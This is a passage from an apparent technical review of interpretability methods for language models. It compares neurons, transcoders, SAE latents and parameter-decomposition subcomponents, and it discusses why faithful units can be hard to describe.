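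These counts are rough because they rely on a single rater, who was also an author. Judging units by the examples that activate them most strongly probably also favours neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports that in a similar automated test on Gemma 3 4B, neurons did about as well as transcoder latents on their strongest activations, but noticeably worse on examples from the whole activation range.

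### Small circuits of neurons

Neurons would be impractical units if every task involved a great many of them. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied this with a grammar task, in which Llama 3.1 8B has to continue "The parents" with "are" and not "is". They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the choice of verb, kept the highest-ranked ones and set all the others to their average activations. Their measure of faithfulness is

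$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{none})}{m(\text{model}) - m(\text{none})}$$

where $m$ is the model's score for the right verb form minus its score for the wrong one, and "none" means that every neuron is at its average.

About 200 neurons were enough for a nearly perfect score, roughly the same number of units as a circuit of SAE latents needs. Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse, partly because their units were entries of the MLP's output vector, each of which is a sum over many neurons. Circuits built from those entries were about 100 times larger. Arora and colleagues also traced how the model answers prompts that ask for the capital of the state a city is in. They found small groups of neurons for steps such as getting from the city to its state, and changing those neurons could change the model's answer.

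One argument that neurons are a more faithful basis than learned latents is that a circuit of neurons has no uninterpreted error terms. This is an advantage, but the grammar test covers only four types of sentence and removes everything outside the circuit at once. It shows that a few neurons can produce one behaviour, but not that each of them has a single meaning or that so few would be enough for ordinary text.

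### Why an exact unit can be the wrong one

Zero reconstruction error only means that the neurons add up to the layer's output, and many other sets of units add up to the same output. Suppose two neurons are active whenever the text mentions something red. The first is also active on wine and adds the vector (1, 1), while the second is also active on brakes and adds (1, −1). On a text about red paint, the layer outputs (2, 0). The second coordinate cancels out, and the later layers receive a signal for "red" along the first.

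Neither neuron represents "red" by itself. Someone who studied the first one would describe it as "red or wine" and wrongly conclude that red things change the second coordinate. No neuron has the direction (2, 0), but a unit that did would be easier to describe and would give a better account of what the layer does.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* describes a real example in Gemma 3 4B. When the model translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 are active, and all three also respond to unrelated things. No neuron is specific to red. Some transcoder latents at the same layer combine two to four neurons each, and some of these respond more specifically to red. Transcoders were also much better at detecting specific two-word phrases. For each of 1,500 phrases, the researchers picked the latent and the neuron that best detected it and looked at the text that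 activated them most. The latent was active on the phrase in 75.6% of cases and the neuron in almost none.

It is less clear whether the model itself uses these cleaner units. Ye and colleagues compared the directions of a transcoder's latents with those of the neurons in the layer it replaces. For 66% of the latents, no neuron reached a cosine similarity of 0.3, and 41% of the neurons had no counterpart among the latents. In a sample of the unmatched latents, 28% represented concepts. Ye and colleagues could not tell whether the transcoder had separated mixed neurons into simpler parts or learned features that the model doesn't have.

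A test of local behaviour gives some support to the second possibility. A layer's Jacobian is the matrix that describes how a small change in its input changes its output. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, the Jacobian of a transcoder for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with that of the MLP. The latents that closely matched a single neuron reached about 0.3 by themselves, while all the other latents together reached only 0.05. So these other latents added almost nothing to this kind of faithfulness, although they include the units for red and for phrases. The test covers only small changes, so some of them could still predict the effects of larger interventions.

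### Splitting weights into subcomponents

We would have more reason to say that a unit for "red" that draws on several neurons belongs to the model if the unit were part of the model's weights. Parameter decomposition looks for such parts. In the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), each component was as large as the whole model because it had its own value for every weight. APD aimed for faithfulness, minimality and simplicity, which one of its developers discusses in *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (Filan, 2025).

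Its successor, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), uses much smaller pieces and tests them by removing some at random. Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* compares this to Jenga, where players remove blocks without toppling the tower. Researchers applied SPD mainly to toy models. Bushnaq and colleagues then developed adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which adds a search for harmful removals and a penalty that favours simpler pieces.

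VPD writes each weight matrix as a sum:

$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^\top + \Delta$$

Each subcomponent $U_c V_c^\top$ measures how far its input lies along the vector $V_c$ and adds that much of the vector $U_c$ to the output. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, so they can represent features in superposition. The remainder $\Delta$ makes the sum exact, and training keeps it small. As with neurons, an exact sum does not determine which subcomponents are right, so the rest of the method has to select them.

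The choice depends on the causal importance $g$, which a second network estimates for each subcomponent on each token. Training penalises the sum of $g^p$ over all subcomponents, and the exponent $p$ falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. At first, an importance of 0.1 adds 1% as much to the penalty as an importance of 1. By the end it adds 40% as much, so spreading the computation over many slightly important subcomponents no longer keeps the penalty low.

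The importance network's published dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed. The network also reads the whole text, including later tokens that the model doesn't yet have access to, because what the model computes at one token can affect its predictions at later ones. Each subcomponent is simple, but the choice of which ones to look at still comes from a large network that nobody has interpreted.

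To test these estimates, VPD sets each subcomponent's multiplier with a number $r$:

$$m = g + (1 - g)\,r, \qquad 0 \le r \le 1$$

A subcomponent with an importance of 0.3 therefore keeps at least 30% of its strength. Training draws some values of $r$ at random and takes others from the search for harmful removals. Random draws show the typical damage but can greatly underestimate the worst case.

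A search with no limits would be too strict. Suppose 100 subcomponents play no role on the current text but each adds a little interference, 0.01 or −0.01 with random sign. Their total is typically about 0.1 in size, which is too small to disrupt the network. A search that removed only the negative ones would raise the total to about 0.5 and could change the output, even though the decomposition has no real flaw. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the search use the same values of $r$ for every text in a batch when they evaluate a decomposition, so that it has to find flaws that affect many texts.

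### A separate penalty for simplicity

These requirements still allow subcomponents with mixed meanings. Bushnaq and colleagues saw some that took part in two unrelated computations, one when the input pointed strongly along $V_c$ and the other when it pointed the opposite way. Splitting such a subcomponent in two would not lower the importance penalty, because one of the halves would be needed whenever the whole was. They therefore add a penalty of roughly

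$$\sum_c n_c \log_2(1 + n_c)$$

where $n_c$ is the number of tokens in a batch on which subcomponent $c$ is important. A subcomponent that is important on 500 tokens costs 500 × log₂ 501, or about 4,480. Two that are each important on 250 tokens cost about 3,990 together, so the penalty favours the split.

The mixed subcomponent reproduces the weights and the output just as well as the two separate ones, so faithfulness gives no reason to prefer the split. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, setting the penalty too low tends to produce fewer subcomponents with more mixed meanings. VPD's units are therefore readable partly because the penalty favors rarely used subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues arrived at the penalty's formula largely by trial and error, and they are not confident that it is the best choice.

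### How faithful the decomposition is

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They left out the embeddings and decomposed the 24 matrices of the attention layers and MLPs, which contain about 28 million parameters. Of the 38,912 subcomponents, 9,972 were still live at the end of training, meaning their average importance was above one in a million. The model uses an average of 205 of the live ones, or 2.1%, on each token.

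The measured faithfulness of this decomposition depends heavily on the test, ranging from 8% to 82% of pretraining compute recovered. Keeping every subcomponent with an importance above zero recovers 12%, so someone who studies the 205 subcomponents in use on a typical token is relying on the lower end of that range.

In the adversarial test, the KL divergence rises from 0.83 after 20 search steps to 40.2 after 320. Setting all the model's weight matrices to zero gives a divergence of about 67, according to Goodfire. A long enough search can therefore do about 60% as much damage as zeroing the matrices, even though it removes components only as far as the importance estimates allow. Bushnaq and colleagues want a more robust decomposition, but they suggest judging robustness by the removals people would realistically make. For example, an edit that erases some of a model's knowledge of biology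 is unlikely to match the rare combinations that the search finds.

They tried one such edit on a subcomponent in the third layer's MLP that is important where the model is about to complete an emoticon, for instance after a colon. They changed the vector it adds to the output so that the model would continue with "o", and the probability of "o" rose. But conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects. They chose emoticons because few subcomponents seemed to be involved, so the edit shows what is possible in a favourable case.

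VPD increased the model's loss less than transcoders that were trained to reproduce each layer's activations, at every level of sparsity and under three ways of counting active parts. Much of that lead probably comes from VPD's training on the model's output, because the lead disappears when the transcoders are trained on the output too. With 16 active latents per layer and clean inputs, these per-layer transcoders raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD. VPD's remaining advantage is stability, as its loss increase stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 across the three replacement protocols.

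### What the importance threshold removes

To measure interpretability, Bushnaq and colleagues used intruder detection with a language-model judge and put causal importance in the place of activation strength. The scores improved drastically when they ignored importances below 0.1. With that threshold, VPD's subcomponents scored about as well as the latents of locally trained transcoders, and better than those of end-to-end transcoders. They defend the threshold by showing that it barely affects the loss:

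| Subcomponents kept | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

A threshold of 0.1 probably removes mostly noise. Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the loss, but raising it further to 0.5 adds another 0.07, so importances between 0.1 and 0.5 clearly matter, while those below 0.1 seem to matter very little. We would also expect small values from an imperfect estimate, since the importance network won't output exactly zero every time a subcomponent is idle. Bushnaq and colleagues mention often seeing very small values that don't seem meaningful.

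The loss figures don't prove it, though, because an average can hide large effects on rare text. If dropping the small importances raised the loss by 2 on one token in 200 and changed nothing elsewhere, the average would rise by just 0.01. Both rows are also far from the original model's loss of 2.71, so they show that two rough approximations are about equally good.

The comparison also removes all the low-importance subcomponents at once, so opposing effects can cancel out. A more convincing check would set every importance below 0.1 to zero and repeat the random and adversarial ablations. If the KL divergence rose sharply, the threshold would be discarding something the model uses.

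The higher intruder scores can't settle the question either. Weak activity might be hard to interpret because it is noise or because a subcomponent makes small contributions to many unrelated computations, and removing it would raise the score in both cases. Leaving out weak activations also raises the score for SAE latents. The threshold does not obviously give VPD an unfair advantage, since the transcoders in this comparison use BatchTopK, which already drops their weakest activations.

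Even if VPD's threshold discards some real computation, the average loss is much smaller than the loss from keeping only the most active neurons. The ten most active neurons in Gemma-2-2B were nearly as readable as SAE latents but left 84% of the layer's variance unexplained. VPD's threshold loses half a percentage point of pretraining compute, although the decomposition itself had already lost 88%.

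### Whether more capacity leads to more splitting

To test whether VPD is prone to feature splitting, Bushnaq and colleagues trained it with 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 times the original number of subcomponents. The number of live subcomponents stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000, and sparsity and reconstruction hardly changed. (The count is below 9,972 because it includes only subcomponents that activated at least once per million tokens.) In the transcoders, the number of live latents grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size.

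The ablations explain why. Suppose part of a model multiplies its input by 1, and a decomposition replaces it with ten copies, each for a different kind of text and each also multiplying by 1. The remainder $\Delta$ must then be −9 for the total to be 1. The output is correct when only the relevant copy is on, but the other nine copies and the remainder count as unimportant, so ablation can switch them on in any combination. The result can then be anywhere from −8 to 10 times the input, and training would heavily penalise this decomposition. An SAE has no comparable constraint because its unused latents are off.

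Bushnaq and colleagues also looked for splitting directly. They measured the share of units in a small decomposition that had more than one close match in a larger one, counting a cosine similarity above 0.5 between output vectors as a match. The share was 57.0% for per-layer transcoders with about 4,000 and 32,000 latents, and 2.7% for the smallest and largest VPD runs.

This comparison is weaker evidence than the steady count. Even two VPD runs of the same size have an average best similarity of only 0.48 between output vectors, so many subcomponents would have no match above 0.5, let alone two. The low figure in this comparison could partly reflect how much VPD's results vary between runs.

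SPD once seemed to split subcomponents when the importance penalty was too high. Bushnaq and colleagues later found that most of this splitting came from a training detail that allowed negative multipliers, and it largely disappeared when they fixed that.

### Subcomponents that text examples describe badly

Many of VPD's subcomponents are easy to describe from the text where they are important. In the second attention layer, one responds to forms of the word "it", another to conjunctions such as "and" and "but", and a third to newlines and the end-of-text marker.

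Two of the most important subcomponents in that layer are of a different kind. An attention layer selects information from earlier tokens by comparing "queries" from the current token with "keys" from the earlier ones. Several heads do this in parallel. One subcomponent of the query matrix is important on 96.7% of tokens, and one of the key matrix on 99.8%. Together they make several heads attend to the most recent tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues inferred this from the weights, which show that the two subcomponents interact strongly at short distances and weakly or negatively at longer ones. They confirmed it by removing the query subcomponent, which greatly reduced attention to recent tokens. Removing most other query subcomponents had little effect.

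Reading examples would not have revealed this role, because nearly all text activates both subcomponents. Intruder detection would hardly work either, because there is almost no inactive text to use as the intruder. The pair shows that VPD can find units that are almost always active, even though its penalties favour rarely active ones. But Bushnaq and colleagues expect the method to have trouble separating several circuits in one layer if the model used all of them on every token.

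The automatic labels also missed a role that depends on position. Two other query subcomponents in the same layer tend to be active on the tokens just after the first token of a text, whatever those tokens are. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the labels from up to 30 examples per subcomponent, each with at most 20 tokens on either side of the active one, along with statistics on which tokens were common there. The examples did not include each token's position in the text, so the only clue was the unusually short context before the active token, which a model looking for shared words or topics could easily overlook.

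## Why a unit that does real work can be hard to name

VPD's query subcomponent for recent tokens has a clear effect on the model, but that effect is hard to see in examples of text. A unit that matters to the output might get a poor description for at least three reasons. The judge may have seen only the text that activates the unit, not the unit's effects. The unit may do its job only in combination with others. Or people may have no concept that matches it. Better tools can solve the problem if the judge lacked information, but if people lack the concept, there may be no short description to find.

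### Descriptions that cover only the input side

A description based on the text that activates a unit covers what turns the unit on, which may differ from what the unit does. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, give the example of a latent that is active on text about business and financial competition. When they amplified it, the model wrote more about war. Phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war" make the connection clear, but someone who saw only the inputs would not have predicted the effect.

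Early evidence of this gap came from *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), which examined 300 of GPT-4's highest-scoring descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL. On average, a neuron was active on 64% of the test phrases that matched its description, and only 50% of the phrases that activated it matched the description.

The same study also tested the descriptions by changing neurons' activations. For example, the model reads "The year after 2023 is", but some neurons get the activations they would have had if the year were 2000. If those neurons carry the year, the model should answer 2001. Neurons chosen for their GPT-4 descriptions did about as well as randomly chosen ones on most tasks, with numbers as the one exception. Neurons chosen because their activity closely matched the relevant words did far better. So the layer did contain neurons that carried these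 concepts, but the descriptions were a poor guide to finding them.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues developed a similar test for SAE latents. They hold a latent at a high activation while the model continues phrases such as "I think", and do the same for two random latents. A judge then reads the description and picks which of the three sets of texts matches it, so guessing would score 33%. For latents in the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, descriptions written from activating text scored 49.2%, and descriptions written from the tokens most promoted by the latent's direction scored 56.5%. Combining the two kinds of evidence improved on the best single method by 6 to 10 points, on this test and on a test of which inputs activate the latent.

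They also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 latents whose descriptions had passed both tests:

| Relation between the descriptions | Share of latents |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| The two combine into a fuller meaning, as with business and war | 23% |
| The output description is more general | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

*From Input to Output* found even less overlap. Its system describes a latent's input side and output side separately, then adds a third description of how they are connected. Of 250 latents, 215 had good descriptions on both sides, and for 70.7% of these the two sides differed in meaning. Most of the differences made sense. For example, one latent is active on "tourism" and promotes the names of destinations such as Malibu and Puglia. For 7% of the 215, the two sides had no established connection, as with a latent that is active on "progress"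 and promotes British English forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry".

The exact shares depend on what a language model and the researchers counted as the same meaning. But both studies suggest that an input description alone misses something about the output in more than half of the latents that people can describe well.

### Latents that direct attention

Looking at the tokens that a latent promotes won't help if its main effect is on another part of the network. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, calculate several possible effects directly from the weights, without using any text. To find the tokens that a latent promotes, they multiply its direction by the matrix that turns the residual stream into token scores. To find its effect on attention, they multiply the direction by the query and key matrices of each attention head in the next layer. The attention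 score between latent $i$ at one token and latent $j$ at an earlier one is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $q_i$ and $k_j$ are the resulting query and key vectors and $d$ is their length. A latent with a large $q_i$ can change which earlier tokens the model attends to, even if it promotes no particular word.

Liu and Deng count a latent as semantic if its ten most promoted tokens are similar in spelling and in meaning, and if its effect is concentrated on a few tokens. About a quarter of the latents in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B passed. This figure depends heavily on the thresholds. Liu and Deng set each threshold at the median for a layer two thirds of the way through the model, so half the latents in that layer fail each criterion by construction. A latent that fails may still have a clear description based on the text that activates it.

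Liu and Deng used the weights to pick out latents that should concentrate a head's attention on a few targets, then removed them on the prompts that activated them most. In 93 to 100% of comparisons, this changed the head's attention more than removing a control latent that was active at the same position, and the median effect was at least 43 times as large. In the Gemma models, latents that failed the semantic criteria tended to have higher attention scores than those that met them, although the two groups overlapped a lot. In the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, latents that respond to particular input tokens could have the higher scores instead.

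Latents can therefore have strong and predictable effects that a description in terms of words would miss. But each latent was removed on the prompt where it was most active, so we don't know how much these latents matter in ordinary text.

### Interpretability and steering

Steering means adding a latent's direction to the activations to change what the model writes. If descriptions often miss a latent's effects, SAEs with high interpretability scores may not be much better for steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues tested this in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) with 90 SAEs on three language models. The SAEs covered five designs and six levels of sparsity, and each had about 16,000 latents.

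The interpretability score was SAEBench's autointerp score. The steering score was based on 100 latents sampled from each SAE, with each latent's direction added while the model followed simple instructions. A judge gave each text three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it expressed the latent's concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so a text rated 0 on any of them scores zero.

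Wang and colleagues then compared every SAE with every other, which gives 90 × 89 / 2 = 4,005 pairs. A pair agrees if the more interpretable SAE also steers better. Ignoring ties, Kendall's rank correlation is

$$\tau = \frac{\text{agreeing pairs} - \text{disagreeing pairs}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The result was 0.298, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.42, so the more interpretable SAE was also better at steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected if the two scores were unrelated.

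The link depended on sparsity. These are the correlations among SAEs with the same target L0:

| L0 | 50 | 80 | 160 | 320 | 520 | 820 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.18 | −0.22 | −0.05 |

Each column covers only 15 SAEs, and only the correlation at an L0 of 50 is clearly different from zero. The correlations average 0.17, so part of the overall correlation may come from sparser SAEs doing better on both scores.

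We would expect a weak link if descriptions come from inputs, because the judge looks for the described concept in the steered text. A latent described as "tourism" that makes the model write about Malibu might get a low rating even though its effect is strong and sensible. Steering can also fail for reasons unrelated to the description, for instance when the added direction makes the text less fluent.

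Wang and colleagues next selected latents by how much they affect the model's next prediction. They measured how evenly the model spreads its probability over the $k$ most likely tokens:

$$C_k = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \text{top } k} \ln p_j$$

They amplified each latent, ranked the latents by how much $C_k$ changed in either direction, and kept the group that steered best. The average steering score rose from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma-2-2B, from 0.171 to 0.399 on Qwen-2.5-3B and from 0.142 to 0.289 on Gemma-2-9B. These scores are still low on a scale that goes up to 2.

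After this selection, the correlation with interpretability was −0.07, with an interval from −0.20 to 0.07. Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the latents that steer most effectively. However, this correlation uses a different measure from the earlier one. It compares interpretability with the percentage gain from selection, not with the steering score after selection. An invented example shows why this matters:

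| SAE | Interpretability | Steering before | Steering after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 100% |
| B | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 150% |

The more interpretable SAE steers better both before and after selection, but gains less from it. Interpretability can therefore still be linked to steering even when its correlation with the gain is near zero. The interpretability score is also an average over the whole SAE, so we can't tell from this result whether the selected latents are hard to describe. The initial correlation of 0.298 is better evidence that interpretability and steering differ.

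### Units that work in combination

Some units may be impossible to describe fully on their own because their effect depends on which other units are active. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) looked for such cases in a well-understood part of GPT-2 small. This part handles sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the correct next word is "Mary". Earlier work had identified the attention heads that detect which name occurs twice and where, avoid that name, and copy the other one.

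Makelov and colleagues could build a dictionary by hand because the task is so well understood. They describe each sentence by the name to predict, the repeated name and the order of the two. The vector for each property is the average activation over sentences with that property, minus the overall average. To change the predicted name in a head's activations, they subtract the old name's vector and add the new one's. More than 80% of the time, these edits led to the same prediction as swapping in activations from a real sentence with the new property.

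SAEs trained on the same activations were harder to control. Changing up to six latents in SAEs trained only on such sentences could reliably edit the order of the names but had little success with the name to predict. SAEs trained on web text often needed changes to 32 or more latents.

Makelov and colleagues suggest that the SAEs represent names by small overlapping groups. In a simple version with four names, each latent covers two names and each name activates two latents:

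- Latent 1 covers Mary and Anna.
- Latent 2 covers Anna and John.
- Latent 3 covers John and Paul.
- Latent 4 covers Paul and Mary.

Anna is then the combination of latents 1 and 2. Suppose that the latents' directions are at right angles and that a later head scores each name by how many of its two latents are active. The table shows what happens when we remove latent 1:

| Latents active | Mary | Anna | John | Paul |
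|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (Anna) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Only 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 4 (Mary) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Removing latent 1 leaves the model unable to choose between Anna and John in a sentence about Anna, and between Mary and Paul in a sentence about Mary. The label "Mary or Anna" perfectly predicts where latent 1 is active, but nobody could predict either effect from it without knowing about the other latents. A judge might also suspect that such an arbitrary pair of names was noise.

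The real SAEs were less regular than this. In the SAE for one head, one latent covered 23 names and another only one. Descriptions of single latents were still somewhat useful. When Makelov and colleagues kept only the latents that fitted a description fairly well (an F1 score of at least 0.6), the model often retained much of its performance on the task. With the SAEs trained on these sentences, using descriptions to choose latents for editing worked almost as well as searching for the best latents without descriptions.

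These results show that latents can depend on one another, but they don't show that GPT-2 represents names in overlapping groups. The hand-built dictionary has one vector for each name and gives better control, so the overlap probably comes from the SAEs. Makelov and colleagues found another SAE fault at a head that uses both names. The two names affected the head's behaviour about equally, but the SAEs found many latents for the name to predict and few for the repeated name, whose vectors were slightly shorter. When the researchers shrank the longer vectors, latents for the repeated name appeared. No description of a latent in the original SAEs would have captured this property, even though it affected the model's behaviour and was easy to name.

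*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested a model's own units, its neurons, and found no task where changing a single one changed the model's behaviour in the expected way. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons whose activity best matched a concept, which was still hundreds of neurons, accounted for about 80% of the layer's effect. In that model, a description of one neuron could at best cover a small part of how the layer handles a concept.

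### When people lack the concept

Even with full information about a unit and its partners, we might have no word for what it represents. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, provide a theory of this case. They measure the length of an explanation in bits and divide it into two costs:

$$L = \underbrace{L(D) + \sum_f L(f)}_{\text{structure}} + \underbrace{L_{\text{int}}}_{\text{fit to the reader's concepts}}$$

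$D$ is the diagram of how the parts connect, and $L(f)$ is the length of an exact description of what part $f$ computes. Both depend only on the decomposition. $L_{\text{int}}$ is the length of the description needed to relate the parts to concepts the reader already has, so it differs between readers.

A decomposition can be structurally simpler but harder to understand. Suppose part of a medical model takes a patient's age, weight, pulse and temperature and passes them to ten later units. Connecting each measurement to each unit separately takes 4 × 10 = 40 numbers. If all ten units use the four measurements in the same proportions, we can instead combine the measurements in one shared unit, which takes four numbers to compute and ten to pass on, or 14 in total. The output is exactly the same.

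At 8 bits per number, and ignoring the diagram, the structural cost falls from 320 to 112 bits. But the shared unit is a weighted sum of four measurements that has no familiar name. If each measurement costs 10 bits to explain and the shared unit costs 150, we have:

| | Separate connections | One shared unit |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | 320 | 112 |
| Fit to the reader's concepts | 40 | 190 |
| Total | 360 | 302 |

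The shared unit makes the whole explanation shorter, although the unit is harder to understand than any of the measurements. If explaining it took 250 bits instead, the total would be 402 bits and the original version would be better. Explaining it to a nurse who already uses a similar score to judge how ill patients are might take only 20 bits. Gauderis and colleagues give the general rule that a simpler decomposition improves the explanation only if it shortens the description of the structure by at least as much as it lengthens the explanation of the concepts.

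The paper also proves that simplification always helps if the code used to measure structure gives shorter descriptions to decompositions that people find easier to interpret. But this condition assumes the agreement between simplicity and interpretability that researchers want to establish. The paper has no experiments, and it describes the conceptual cost as subjective and less explored. So the theory shows how a faithful unit could be hard to name, but not how often this happens. No experiment in this section demonstrates a unit that has a well-understood role but that people cannot describe even with good tools.

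### Telling these cases apart from a bad decomposition

One objection is that anyone can defend a poor decomposition by calling its units "hard to name". A latent that mixes two features, or corrects another transcoder's errors, may also affect the output and activate on an odd collection of texts. If researchers assume that every incoherent unit represents a concept people lack, low interpretability scores can never count against a method.

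The explanations do make different predictions, however:

| Explanation | Predicting new interventions | Agreement between random seeds | Better tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge saw only the inputs | Works for single units | Likely | Lead to a good description |
| The unit works with others | Works only for groups | Groups may agree when single units do not | Help if the judge sees the whole group |
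| People lack the concept | Works for single units | Likely | Still lead to no short description |
| The decomposition is bad | Fails in new conditions | Often poor | Help little or inconsistently |

Predicting new interventions is the most direct of these tests because it doesn't require naming the unit. Researchers could use the weights to predict the effect of changing a unit in an unfamiliar context, and check the prediction in the original model. Liu and Deng's attention experiments are a partial version of this test. But they tested each latent where it was most active, and an arbitrary direction could also affect attention if its query vector were large. A harder test would include weak activations and changes to several latents at once. The end-to-end transcoders failed a comparable test when their losses rose sharply under a different replacement protocol.

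Agreement between seeds is weaker evidence, because every seed may reproduce a fault that the training loss favours. Makelov and colleagues found that in one attention head, the SAEs split the order of the two names, which has only two values, into ten or more latents with no clear meaning. These latents were more similar across random seeds and training datasets than chance would predict, so they were not just accidents of training. In a toy model with two clusters of activations, an SAE with many randomly placed latents could achieve a lower loss than an SAE with one latent per cluster.

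Some latents seem hard to name only because of the limits of the tool describing them. The system in *From Input to Output* stores methods that worked on earlier latents and reuses them. After it practiced on 120 latents, the share of new latents for which all three descriptions passed rose from 58% to 92%. Repeated attempts may account for some of the system's success, because it can revise a description up to ten times and chooses the best version using the same scores that determine whether the description passes.

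Gur-Arieh and colleagues activated some latents that had seemed dead by writing new prompts from the tokens connected with each latent's direction. The prompts activated 62% of these latents they tested in the residual stream and 9% of those in MLPs. Most of those that activated needed only a start-of-text marker and a single token. They had lacked descriptions because no text in the original dataset activated them. Such methods still depend on the model's vocabulary, and the researchers expect them to struggle with latents that represent position.

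A good description from a better tool does not prove that a unit is faithful, since latents from random networks can also score well. Gauderis and colleagues suggest the stricter requirement that a description contain enough detail to reconstruct what the unit computes to within a chosen error. The description "Mary or Anna" would not meet this requirement because it leaves out the direction that latent 1 adds to the activations. A formula for the shared medical unit would meet it, even though the unit has no everyday name.
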